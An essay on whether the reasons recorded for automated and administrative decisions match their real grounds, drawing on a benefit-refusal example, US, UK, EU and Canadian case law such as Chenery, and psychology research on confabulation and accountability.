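# Recorded reasons, consistency and after-the-fact justification in automated institutional decisions

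## Explaining, justifying and contesting a decision

Benefit offices, immigration departments, courts and lenders make decisions about individuals, and the law often requires them to give reasons. A person who loses can use those reasons to decide whether to appeal, and whoever hears the appeal can use them to review the decision. Traditionally, the official who decided a case also wrote the reasons. Software now makes or recommends many of these decisions, and language models (programs that generate text) can write the reasons, sometimes after the outcome has been decided.

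Much of the argument about these systems is about whether the recorded reasons are the ones that produced the decision, and what an appeal is worth if they are not. A related argument is about consistency. Two officials may decide the same file differently, and researchers call this unwanted variation noise. A single program that treats every file the same way removes it, but people who appeal sometimes depend on the second official seeing the case differently from the first.

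### A refusal at the benefit office

An invented example helps to define the terms. A woman claims a monthly benefit. Households with a monthly income above 2,000 do not qualify. The office's software adds up the payments into her account and gets 2,150, so the office refuses the claim. Her income is actually 1,900, but the software counted one payment of 250 twice.

A feature is a piece of recorded information used in an automated decision, here the income figure. A threshold is a cut-off value, here 2,000. A model is the procedure that turns features into an output. In the benefit case, the model is only an addition and a comparison. In lending, it is usually a formula that a computer has fitted to the records of past borrowers. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) use such a model as their running example in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*. It takes in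 the applicant's income, employment status, existing debt and credit history, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for the likelihood that the applicant will fail to repay. If the number exceeds the threshold, the lender refuses the loan.

The features on file may differ from the true ones. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) uses notation that separates the two, and it applies easily to the benefit case. Here d is the office's rule, x is the claimant's true income and x̃ is the income on file. The office computed d(x̃) = d(2,150), a refusal, when it should have computed d(x) = d(1,900), a grant. The rule is fine and only the data are wrong. A lender has a further source of error, because it never knows the true probability that someone with these features will repay and has to rely on the model's estimate.

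The operative ground of a decision is the consideration that produced it, which here is the income figure of 2,150. The recorded reasons are the grounds the office writes down when it decides, where the claimant and a reviewer can read them. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches the operative ground. A faithful reason can still contain a factual error. "We refused because your income is 2,150" would be faithful even though the claimant's income is not 2,150.

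### How it happened and why anyone should accept it

An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons for accepting it. An explanation fails if the decision did not come about that way. A justification fails if its reasons do not support the decision, regardless of how it was made.

Henin and Le Métayer distinguished explanation from justification in automated systems. As Tajouri and colleagues report their view, explanations are descriptive and pass knowledge from the system to the person. Justifications are normative and judge the outcome by a standard from outside the system, such as a law or an ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues keep the distinction but do not require an outside standard. In their view, justifying a decision means trying to win the other person's reasoned agreement, and appealing to an external norm is only one way to do that.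 They give the example of a refused loan. The lender explains that the applicant's income is below the level needed to cover the instalments. The applicant can fully understand this and still ask who chose that level. The lender starts to justify the refusal when it adds that the level comes from statistical models and regulatory guidelines, and that it protects applicants from debts they cannot afford.

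For benefit claims, Henin and Le Métayer's version seems the more useful of the two. The outside standard is the legislation, and a reviewer can check a refusal against it without asking whether the claimant is convinced. People may find an unlawful refusal persuasive or be furious about a lawful one. Tajouri and colleagues acknowledge that a justification may be strategic. They imagine an employer who filters out applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy, when the address is a proxy for wealth or ethnicity. They also allow a justification to appeal to a norm that played no part in the system's design, as long as the system's results comply with it. A justification can therefore be sound as a justification without revealing the actual ground for the decision.

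Several authors think that research on automated systems has concentrated too heavily on explaining decisions rather than justifying them. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, treats the explanation of an algorithm's output as only a heuristic for how a decision came about, which leaves open why anyone took it. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that contesting a decision requires openness about its rationale as well as about the system. Muralidharan and Savulescu go further, arguing that understanding why an algorithm's decision is correct helps people contest it more than seeing how the algorithm works.

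The benefit case counts against that last claim, at least for errors of fact. The claimant needs the figure to find the duplicate payment, and even a good defence of the 2,000 limit would not lead her to it. If her complaint were that the limit ignores her medical costs, she would need the rationale instead. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) summarises a 2020 work by Sarra, who seems right that contesting a decision means arguing against its substance, which requires both a description of how the decision was made and a justification of why.

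### Three things called "post hoc"

Lawyers, computer scientists and people who study language models use the phrase "post hoc" (Latin for "after this") to mean rather different things.

In court, after-the-fact justification occurs when a lawyer defends an agency's refusal on a ground that the official never mentioned. The lawyer probably had no part in the decision and has a client to protect. American courts treat such late reasons as suspect.

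In computer science, a post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output computed after the output is produced. The term does not imply that anyone is defending the decision. One common method makes many small changes to the applicant's features, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula may describe the model well or badly, and Tajouri and colleagues caution that it reflects the model's behaviour for cases similar to one applicant's, not necessarily its overall logic. They add that a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short weighted sum, typically provides a more accurate explanation.

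With language models, after-the-fact justification means text that the model generates after its own verdict. A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes each one from the text so far, including its own output. If an office asks a model for a verdict and then for reasons, and the verdict is "refuse", the model writes the reasons as a continuation of a refusal. This order does not show whether the reasons match what produced the verdict, which has to be tested by experiment. In other systems, a separate program refuses the claim and the language model only drafts the letter. The letter can then report the actual ground for refusal only if somebody has told the model what it was.

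An explanation given after a decision can still be true. An official may remember correctly on Friday why she refused a claim on Monday. Anyone with access to the benefit software can test whether income decided the case by changing it from 2,150 to 1,900, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the refusal becomes a grant. But Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, a preprint about what a decision record must contain, points out that a reader cannot tell an accurate later record from a rationalisation. Brandes therefore wants the deciding authority to make the record when it issues the decision.

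After-the-fact justification has a worse problem, which is selection. It consists of reasons that someone finds or writes once the outcome is fixed, and chooses because they support that outcome. The file on a real person contains a lot, and a capable writer can find something in it for either result. Suppose a convincing letter would have appeared whether the refusal was sound or mistaken:

P(convincing letter | sound refusal) ≈ P(convincing letter | mistaken refusal)

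A reviewer therefore learns almost nothing from the letter about which kind of refusal this was. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the writer gets better, so fluency makes this kind of letter weaker evidence. The reasons may still be good, and a reviewer can check each one against the law and the facts, but their quality is little evidence of how the office reached its decision.

### Getting a decision corrected, or getting a better one next time

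Contestability is the practical ability to challenge a past decision and have it corrected if it is wrong, whereas recourse is advice on what to change to get a different decision in future. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, recourse assumes that the decision was valid, while a person who contests it starts from the presumption that it may be wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse is cooperative but contesting is adversarial, because an institution that helps people find its errors may lose trust or face liability.

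The benefit office could truthfully tell the claimant, "Had your monthly income been 150 lower, you would have qualified." Computer scientists call this kind of statement a counterfactual explanation. If she takes it as advice on how to qualify, she might cut her working hours and apply again with a true income of 1,750. If the software still counts the payment twice, it will record 2,000, and she will get the benefit. She will have given up 150 a month to get a benefit she was already entitled to.

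The same sentence could also lead her to the error if she works backwards from it to 2,150 and compares that figure with her own accounts. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage to an applicant called Aisha because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual about the ratio would alert her to the mistake, but many counterfactuals are true of any one refusal, and nothing ensures that she receives one about the ratio. An institution could also pick the true statements that suit it, a practice that Huang and Grote, following Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, call explanation hacking.

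Their simpler remedy for bad data is to show people the record and ask them to confirm it. They say this guarantees the discovery of any error, but that claim is too strong. Freiesleben and colleagues observe that people can overlook mistakes even in information they entered themselves. Asking people to check the record still seems more likely to uncover errors than waiting for the right counterfactual to reveal them.

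Authors disagree about how much "contestability" should cover. Huang and Grote define it narrowly, as providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. They count review, correction and rerunning the procedure as forms of revocation. The information must be good enough to trigger a review, but it need not be enough to overturn the decision. Alfrink and colleagues treat contestability as a property of the whole system, which stays open to human intervention from its design onwards. Their framework lists five features of such a system, including human review on request and tools for outside scrutiny, and six practices for the people who develop and run it.

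Huang and Grote defend the narrow definition by arguing that different audiences need different information. Audits and accuracy figures may justify using a model on a whole population, which is what Huang and Grote mean by "justification", without helping a claimant whose file contains a wrong number. That is a good reason to keep the letter separate from the audit. But the narrow definition leaves out a lot. A claimant with a perfect letter and nobody to appeal to has contestability only in the narrow sense, and Huang and Grote acknowledge that a real challenge also depends on background conditions such as legal safeguards.

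### Three letters to the same claimant

Suppose there is somebody to send it to, and consider what the office might write. One possibility is to state the rule and the figures:

> We have refused your claim. Households with a monthly income above 2,000 do not qualify. Our records show that your income last month was 2,150.

The claimant knows that she received 1,900. The difference is 250, the size of one payment on her bank statement, so she can make a fair guess at what happened. The mismatch alone should trigger a review, and the bank statement, which shows only one payment of 250, should be enough to overturn the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues explain why the office would find this hard to dispute. An income of 1,900 qualifies under the office's own rule, so to maintain the refusal it would have to question that rule. A list of the payments behind the total would have made her task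 even easier.

The office could instead write this:

> Your claim was unsuccessful. Criteria not met.

This is true, or at least matches what the software did, but she can't check any of it. She can appeal, but she has to guess what grounds to give, and she may well assume that the office is right and give up. If she does appeal, a reviewer who recalculates her income from the bank records will find the duplicate without her help, but one who looks only at the points she raises will probably miss it.

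Or a language model, which has the outcome and some of the file but not the operative ground, drafts the letter:

> This benefit supports households that cannot meet their basic costs. You have been steadily employed for four years and your rent is low for your area. Your circumstances therefore do not show the level of need the scheme is meant to address.

Every fact in the letter may be correct, but neither the software nor any official considered her job or her rent. She will now collect evidence about rents in the district, and a reviewer may spend an hour deciding whether four years in a job shows a lack of need. If she wins that argument, the income on file is still 2,150, and the software may refuse her again next month. If she loses, the reviewer will have upheld the refusal for a reason that played no part in it. In one respect she is worse off than with a bare "criteria not met",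 which at least left her aware that she did not know the reason.

Brandes's terms describe how these letters differ. Adequacy is whether the answers in a record are specific enough to use, fidelity (faithfulness, in the vocabulary above) is whether the record is true to the decision, and the merits are whether the decision was right. The letter with the income figure is adequate and faithful, so the claimant can discover that the decision it reports is wrong. "Criteria not met" is visibly inadequate to any reader. The letter about her job and rent fails on fidelity, which Brandes argues no check on the record alone can establish. To detect that failure, she or the reviewer would need something from outside the letter, such as the income record or a chance to run the software again with the right number.

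The scheme may in fact have a separate test of need, and she may fail it. The office could then openly refuse her on that ground in a new decision, and she could respond to it. The office would still have to correct the income figure.

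## How courts came to judge decisions by their recorded reasons

An American federal agency that wants to refuse someone on a new ground must likewise make a new decision. If the agency keeps the old refusal and has a lawyer defend it in court on the new ground, the agency will usually lose. Judges worked out this rule in disputes about railways and utility shares.

### Experts whom outsiders could not check

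Between 1850 and 1890 the American railways grew from 9,000 to 166,000 miles of track, and neither courts nor state legislatures knew enough about the business to say what a "just and reasonable" freight rate was. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to regulate the railways with a specialist staff. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces a lasting problem to this change. When a government hires experts to deal with a complicated industry, judges, legislators and voters find it harder to check the government's work, because they would need the same expertise to tell a good decision from a bad one. A business that thought the commissioners had misread the market could do little to challenge them.

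At first the courts gave the ICC very little power. In 1897 the Supreme Court held that Congress had never authorised it to set rates, and Congress had to pass statutes in 1906 and 1910 to give it that authority. But in 1910 the Court declined to question the wisdom of an ICC order unless the order was arbitrary, and in 1913 it held that courts could check whether the commission had followed a fair procedure and had enough evidence in its written record. A judge who didn't know what shipping wheat from Iowa to Chicago should cost could still check whether anything in the record supported the rate.

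Caputo concludes that courts could now ensure that agencies gave reasons, but not that the reasons were good. That seems right for technical judgments. However, judges can recognise a bad legal reason without technical expertise, and the leading case on recorded reasons began with one.

### The Chenery case, twice

In 1937 the Federal Water Service Corporation was a holding company that owned shares in water, gas and electricity suppliers in thirteen states. It needed approval for a reorganisation from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. Under its managers' fourth plan, the owners of preferred stock would exchange it for common stock in a new company. While the SEC was considering the plans, the managers bought 12,407 of the 159,269 preferred shares on the open market. The exchange would have given them more than 10 per cent of the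 new common stock, and they admitted that they had bought the shares to protect their interests in the company.

The SEC found no fraud or concealment and accepted that the managers had paid a fair price. It still refused to let their shares convert like everyone else's, and approved an amended plan that required them to surrender the shares for what they had paid plus 4 per cent interest.

The SEC's stated reason was that managers are fiduciaries, people who owe others a legal duty of loyalty, and that existing judge-made rules barred them from buying shares during a reorganisation, even if they acted honestly. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed that the managers were fiduciaries but could find no such rule. The precedents the SEC relied on dealt with matters such as fraud and the duties of formal trustees. Courts did not stop company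 officers from buying the company's shares merely because they were officers.

By then the SEC's lawyers had a better argument. They told the Court that managers control the timing of a reorganisation, and that the SEC knew from long experience how much power this gave managers, so the fairness of each purchase did not matter. Frankfurter accepted that the statute allowed the SEC to weigh such considerations. But the SEC had not relied on them when it made the order, so the Court refused to uphold the order on that ground and sent the case back.

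Appeal courts treat lower courts differently from agencies. If a trial judge reaches the right result for the wrong reason, the appeal court upholds it, since sending the case back to get the same judgment again would be a waste. Frankfurter justified the difference by comparing the SEC to a jury. If a judgment depends on a fact that only a jury may find, and no jury has found it, appeal judges cannot find it themselves. Congress had likewise left it to the SEC to judge what would harm investors, and the SEC had not yet made that judgment. By contrast, the Supreme Court regularly upholds federal legislation on grounds other than the ones Congress stated, as Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*.

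The company that emerged from the reorganisation then asked the SEC to treat the managers' shares like all the others. In February 1945 the SEC refused, this time relying on the statute and its own experience. It reasoned that managers could move the share price through their decisions on dividends and accounts, and had special opportunities to learn early what the SEC was thinking. A manager buying shares would be tempted to run the reorganisation so that the public sold cheaply. Since nobody could realistically prove that this had not happened, the managers' good faith made no difference.

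A lower court thought the 1943 ruling barred the SEC from doing this. In 1947 the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and upheld the refusal. Justice Frank Murphy, who had dissented in 1943, wrote that the earlier ruling had decided only that the first order could not stand on the reasons originally given, and that the SEC's legal mistake had not entitled the managers to win. He added that an agency must state its grounds clearly enough that a court does not have to guess at them.

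Justice Robert Jackson dissented, and Frankfurter joined him. The SEC had issued the same order with no new evidence and no new law, and Jackson thought this made judicial review "a hopeless formality for the litigant". He mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's experience with a problem that the majority itself said was new to the agency. He also objected that the SEC still had not committed to a general rule, so it could take one manager's shares and overlook another's.

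Frankfurter had a general rule in mind from the start. Nine days before the 1943 ruling, Frankfurter (1943) wrote to Chief Justice Stone that such a rule from the SEC would have created "a totally different situation". Although the opinion was about the importance of stating one's grounds, he explained that he had only implied this point because the SEC might take a plain statement as a hint to issue a rule.

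### What the managers got

After two Supreme Court cases, the managers got their money back plus interest, which is what the SEC had offered in 1941. The Chenery rule entitles a losing party to a decision by the right body, on grounds that the body itself has stated and that can legally support the decision, but it does not entitle the party to a different result.

The SEC's reasons in 1945 were also close to what its lawyers had argued in 1943. The Court had rejected those arguments when the lawyers made them, but it accepted similar reasons from the commissioners. The difference matters because the commissioners took responsibility for the reasons in a new decision, which the managers could then challenge. But the SEC had already reached the same outcome once and defended it for years, so it is hard to know how open the question was the second time. Having the commissioners adopt the reasons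 also does not remove the problem of selection that affects any after-the-fact justification.

The rule also does not test faithfulness. Frankfurter wrote that courts must judge an order by the grounds that "the record discloses", meaning the recorded reasons. If the commissioners had acted out of dislike for these managers but had written the 1945 opinion at the first attempt, a court applying Chenery would have found nothing wrong with it.

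### From utility shares to welfare payments

In 1946 Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act, which still governs most federal agencies. The Act distinguishes general rules from decisions in particular cases and requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Agencies must publish a concise statement of the basis and purpose of any rule they issue, and must usually give brief grounds when they deny a written application.

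Later cases expanded what the reasons had to cover. In *Burlington Truck Lines v. United States* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court required an agency to justify its choice of remedy as well as its finding that something was wrong. Large trucking companies under union pressure had stopped exchanging freight with small non-union carriers in Nebraska. Twelve of the small carriers formed a company and asked the ICC for a licence to run long-distance routes. The ICC granted part of the licence and considered it irrelevant that other remedies existed, such as ordering the large companies to resume service. Its lawyers later argued that such an order would not have worked, but the ICC had made no such finding, so the Court told it to reconsider.

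In 1965 the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a seemingly inconsistent decision by the National Labor Relations Board, which decides which groups of employees can bargain together. The Board had not explained what distinguished one insurance company's employees from those in similar cases. The Court wanted the Board itself to explain why its decisions differed, and would not accept an explanation from the Board's lawyers. It did not require the Board to decide all of these cases the same way.

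Goldberg v. Kelly (1970) required welfare offices to give reasons for ending a person's payments, a duty that came from the constitutional guarantee of due process rather than from Chenery. New York City had been stopping payments before giving recipients a full hearing. The Supreme Court held that recipients were entitled to notice of the reasons for the proposed cut-off, and to a hearing where they could answer those reasons before the payments stopped. The official deciding the case had to rely on the evidence from the hearing and state the reasons for the decision, though a short statement was enough.

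Some decisions come with no formal reasons. In Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for an expressway through a public park, and the government defended him with sworn statements prepared for the lawsuit. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected these as a basis for review and told the trial judge to review the full record the Secretary had when he decided. If the record was not enough, the judge could question the officials or accept new written findings. The Court warned that new findings would be partly after-the-fact and that judges should view them critically.

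The State Farm case (1983) concerned a road safety regulator's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could detach. The Court held that the regulator had failed to explain why it did not simply require airbags. Under the resulting test, as Caputo summarises it, judges use the record to see whether an agency considered the important aspects of a problem, addressed reasonable alternatives and gave adequate reasons for changing its policy.

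In these cases, the courts took the agency's stated reason as its real one. Department of Commerce v. New York (2019) is the notable exception. The Secretary of Commerce wanted to add a question about citizenship to the 2020 census and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights law. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court found that the evidence before him could have supported adding the question, but it sent the decision back because the voting rights reason "seems to have been contrived".

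The Court emphasised that judges should not normally reject a stated reason just because officials also had other motives. The challengers had also obtained far more than a file of official reasons, including emails and testimony. Few people who are refused a benefit will ever have such evidence.

### Britain, the European Union and Canada

English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but there are important exceptions. In Doody (1993), four prisoners serving mandatory life sentences challenged the Home Secretary, the minister responsible for prisons, over unexplained decisions about how long they had to serve. Lord Mustill reasoned that fairness often requires giving people a chance to make their case, and that they usually cannot do so usefully without knowing what counts against them, so they should be told at least the gist of it.

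The Court of Appeal considered reasons given after a decision in Ermakov (1995). A council had refused to house a homeless applicant, and a housing officer later gave the court a different reason from the one in the refusal letter. The judges held that an official may clarify the original reasons, and may occasionally correct or add to them, but may not replace them. This rule is more flexible than Chenery because it allows for an official who had a good reason but expressed it badly. However, it requires judges to decide whether a later explanation clarifies the original reasons or replaces them.

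The EU treaties require institutions to state reasons for their legal acts. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* says this requirement exists so that individuals can challenge decisions and courts can review them. That purpose also determines when the reasons must be given. In Michel v Parliament (1981), the EU's Court of Justice held that an institution must normally send the reasons with the decision, and that it cannot make up for leaving them out by revealing them in court.

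Canadian judges used to be more willing to fill gaps in officials' reasoning. The Supreme Court of Canada limited this practice in Vavilov (2019), which concerned a man born in Toronto to parents who turned out to be Russian spies. An official had cancelled his citizenship certificate based on a reading of the law that ignored strong arguments against it. The Court held that when an official has to give reasons, judges must start from those reasons and not invent better ones to save the decision. Judges may read a short explanation together with the file, and they do not expect perfection. An official who departs from a long-standing practice has to justify the departure.

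### Why anyone wants the reasons written down

People usually hope that officials who have to write reasons will think harder before they decide. An official who tries to write "your income is above 2,000" has to look up the income, and may notice the duplicate payment. None of the court cases shows how often this works. Caputo also describes agencies that draft their explanations to survive litigation, which is different from working out what to do.

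The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports, so whoever gives it takes on some commitment to decide other cases the same way. If the benefit office refuses one household because its income is above 2,000, it has to refuse the next household with 2,150 or explain the difference. An unforeseen case may justify an exception. The commitment also depends on how specific the reason is, so a vague one such as "Your circumstances do not show the level of need" hardly commits the office to anything.

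Schauer's argument explains what bothered Jackson in 1947, which was that the SEC gave pages of reasons but would not say that it would treat the next set of managers the same way. The argument also explains why an official might prefer to decide without giving reasons, as a jury does, when a case is unusual and any general statement might cause trouble later.

The more immediate benefit for the person who has lost is knowing what to challenge, as Lord Mustill recognised in the prisoners' case. The reasons must also stay the same. If the benefit office can switch its reason from income to need at the hearing, the claimant will have brought the wrong documents, and she may have given up a good appeal against one ground only to face another.

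### Whether the rule costs too much

One objection is that sending a case back is pointless when the agency was plainly right. *Chenery Unmasked* argues that the Court's basic mistake was to make the rule categorical, because relying on later reasons is sometimes sensible. It also argues that courts already evade the rule, which has left the law confused, and that they could replace it with a more pragmatic one because judges made the rule and the constitution does not require it.

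The objection is convincing where the law leaves only one possible answer. Suppose the benefit office had recorded an income of 2,150 and the true figure was 2,100. The recorded reason is wrong, but the claimant is still over the limit, so a new decision would waste time. In Calcutt v. FDIC (2023), a case about sanctions against a banker, the Supreme Court allowed for such cases, but only where the agency would have had to take the same action anyway. Similarly, the Canadian court decided Vavilov's case itself because only one answer was open.

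The argument is much weaker where the official has a choice. A judge who calls a refusal on grounds of need "plainly right" is assessing need, which the legislature left to the official, and may be relying on a file that the claimant never had a chance to answer. A narrow exception for cases where only one outcome was possible seems better than a general appeal to good sense, which would tend to favour whichever side has the better lawyers.

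The other complaint is that procedure accumulates. Caputo cites a recent air pollution standard for which changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Phillips and Moffa (2026), in *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*, describe an SEC rule on companies that buy back their own shares. The SEC used 179 pages to justify 30 pages of rules and forms, but in 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, still found the analysis inadequate. One of the two authors had earlier calculated an average reversal rate of 46 per cent for challenged agency action across the prominent studies up to 2022. He also found no significant link between the length of a rule's explanation and the rule's chances in court.

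So agencies appear to write a great deal for very little protection, but mostly in rules that affect whole industries, where well-funded opponents file long comments hoping the agency will miss one. A benefit office needs only a few lines to state the income limit and the applicant's income.

### Which documents can prove a reason

In January 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *Doe v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (Oldham, 2026) that Chenery barred the department from defending a decision with an explanation it first gave in court. A hospital had reported a surgeon to a national database of practitioners, and the department had refused to remove the report. The surgeon asked it to reconsider, citing documents from his earlier lawsuits. The department replied in a few lines that he was "not eligible for additional administrative review", but in court it said that it had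 examined his evidence and rejected it. Its original explanation also failed, because its own guidebook promised that a request like his would lead to either confirmation of the earlier decision or a revised one. The surgeon won further proceedings, but the report stayed on his file.

If the department had examined the evidence, someone there may have had a memo or an email to prove it. Phillips and Moffa argue that courts should accept such documents, and even sworn statements, as evidence of an agency's reasons at the time of its decision. Agencies could then publish shorter explanations and produce the internal material if they were sued. Shapiro and Murphy, whom they cite, would go further and let agencies defend rules with reasons first raised in court. Stack defends long published explanations because they tell the public what a rule means.

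An email from before the decision is better evidence than a lawyer's argument because nobody wrote it to win the case. But it may show only what a junior employee thought, and an agency that chooses which emails to produce can choose the flattering ones. Courts would have to let the other side see the rest, as the challengers in the census case largely did. Sworn statements written after the lawsuit begins are harder to defend as evidence, and the Court had good reason to reject them in Overton Park. Phillips and Moffa also suggest that the SEC's long hours on the buyback rule show that it did not act arbitrarily, but an agency can spend years on a decision and still reason badly.

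Their proposal is about general rules and would work less well for refusals. A trade association can sue and then read the memos, but a benefit claimant has to decide whether to appeal with only the refusal letter, and an email that surfaces months later comes too late to help.

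## Whether officials' stated reasons are their real ones

A claimant who has only the refusal letter must assume that it gives the official's real reason, and courts usually assume the same. Fourteen years before the Supreme Court laid down the Chenery rule, a federal judge in Texas explained why this assumption might be wrong.

### The judge's hunch

In *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929), Joseph Hutcheson, who had been a judge for eleven years, wrote that he decided easy cases more or less offhand. In difficult cases, he said, he studied all the evidence and arguments, brooded over them, and waited for a hunch about which side should win. He then searched for legal categories that would support the result. He distinguished the judgment itself from the judge's later "rationalization" of it in a written opinion.

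In one patent case, a judge had to decide whether a device was an invention or only a mechanical improvement. He told the lawyers that he would wait for his hunch. When it came, he ruled that the device was an invention and wrote an opinion so full of legal language that both sides accepted the result.

Hutcheson defended this method. He thought the intuition of an experienced judge who had studied the whole case was more reliable than the mechanical use of legal concepts. He had known judges who decided soundly but whose rulings higher courts hardly ever affirmed for the reasons the judges gave. He also thought judges could safely work this way because advocates argued each side.

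Jerome Frank was less trusting. In *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930), he argued that the decisions of judges and juries depend heavily on hidden, highly individual prejudices. Both men are associated with legal realism, an American movement that studied how judges actually decide cases.

A reason written after a hunch can still be the real one. An official may see an income of 2,150, feel at once that the claim will fail, and then write that the income is over the limit. The realists' argument is more worrying when something else, such as the claimant's accent, produced the feeling and the official found a respectable reason afterwards. Hutcheson could not rule this out in his own decisions, since he admitted that he often could no longer see how he had reached them.

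### Getting one's own reasons wrong

Researchers can check whether people report their reasons correctly only if they have another way of knowing what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) mostly found this out by changing one feature of a situation for some people and comparing their responses with everyone else's.

One of their best-known results came about by accident. They asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether it had mattered, virtually everyone said it had not.

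In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered apparently unrelated questions. Memorising "ocean" and "moon", for example, made students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of expected answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students still remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide".

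In the experiment most relevant to officials, students watched one of two filmed interviews with a college teacher who had a European accent. Most of those who saw him being friendly found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most of those who saw him being cold and intolerant found them irritating. The latter group insisted that these features had made them dislike him, but their dislike had actually made the features seem irritating. An official who dislikes a claimant could similarly come to find her answers evasive, and sincerely record evasiveness as the reason for refusing her claim.

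Nisbett and Wilson propose that people who say why they did something are usually judging what would plausibly have caused it, rather than observing the cause directly. This would explain why people who only read descriptions of the experiments predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. It also means reports should be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

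These results have limits. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. They conceded that other causes may have mattered more than the one they varied, and that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argued that their review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have been responding to what the experiments seemed to demand of them.

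Even if the theory is right, it does not imply that officials are usually wrong about their reasons. An income above a published limit is a noticeable and plausible cause of a refusal, so an official who cites it is probably correct. She could more easily be wrong about her reasons when she has to judge whether a claimant is honest or in need.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the person to explain the choice.

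People noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Including those who said later that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26 per cent. Independent raters found the explanations for switched photographs just as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some people praised a feature that only the rejected face had. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph in front of them looked solemn.

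So a confident, detailed explanation is not good evidence that the speaker made the choice for that reason, or even that she made it at all. But choosing between two strangers' faces is quick and has no consequences. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), a later study by the same group, reported choice blindness for the taste of jam and the smell of tea. An immigration officer who has spent a day on a file would surely notice if someone turned her refusal into a grant, but she might not notice if a colleague asked her a year later to defend a ground she had never relied on.

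### Whether the official knows in advance

Having to explain a decision can improve it or make it worse. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the research on when each happens. People tend to think more self-critically if they learn before deciding that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. If they learn this only after committing themselves, they tend to defend what they have already done.

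Someone who does not know what her audience thinks cannot simply tell it what it wants to hear, so she has to anticipate objections from several points of view. These objections can change her mind while she is still undecided, but after she has decided, they threaten a position she would like to keep.

The timing of reasons matters beyond its role under the Chenery rule, because psychological research suggests that officials need to expect scrutiny while they are still deciding. A standing duty to give reasons creates that expectation even if the official writes them last, since she knows from the start that she will have to. A lawyer's request six months after the decision comes too late to create it.

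Who reads the reasons also matters. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which staff from advertising agencies had to judge an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could encourage them to favour information acceptable to the people they answered to. A benefit official will therefore gain little from writing reasons if the only reader is a manager who wants fewer grants. An independent appeal tribunal would be a better audience, provided that claimants appeal.

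### When the reasons "won't write"

Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they tried to justify the result they had in mind, could not, and changed the result. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested whether writing reasons first has this kind of effect on serving Chinese judges.

Liu (2016) describes the design in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, a dissertation that includes an earlier version of the study. Three men rob a woman in her car and flee on a motorcycle. She chases them and hits the motorcycle, and one man later dies. The judges had to decide whether her act was lawful self-defence or manslaughter. Some also learned the legally irrelevant facts that she was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe. Some judges wrote their reasons before deciding, and others decided straight away.

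When judges decided straight away, those who knew about the bribe were significantly harsher than those who didn't, but the difference was much smaller when they wrote reasons first. In a separate test, the defendant had a previous conviction, which the law required judges to take into account. Writing reasons did not reduce the effect of the conviction, so it seems to have weakened the influence of an irrelevant fact without also weakening that of a relevant one.

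The study divided 145 judges among six groups of about 24, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A compulsory one-minute pause worked about as well as writing reasons, so the benefit may come from stopping to think. An office could require such a pause without requiring written reasons, though written reasons would still be useful to the claimant.

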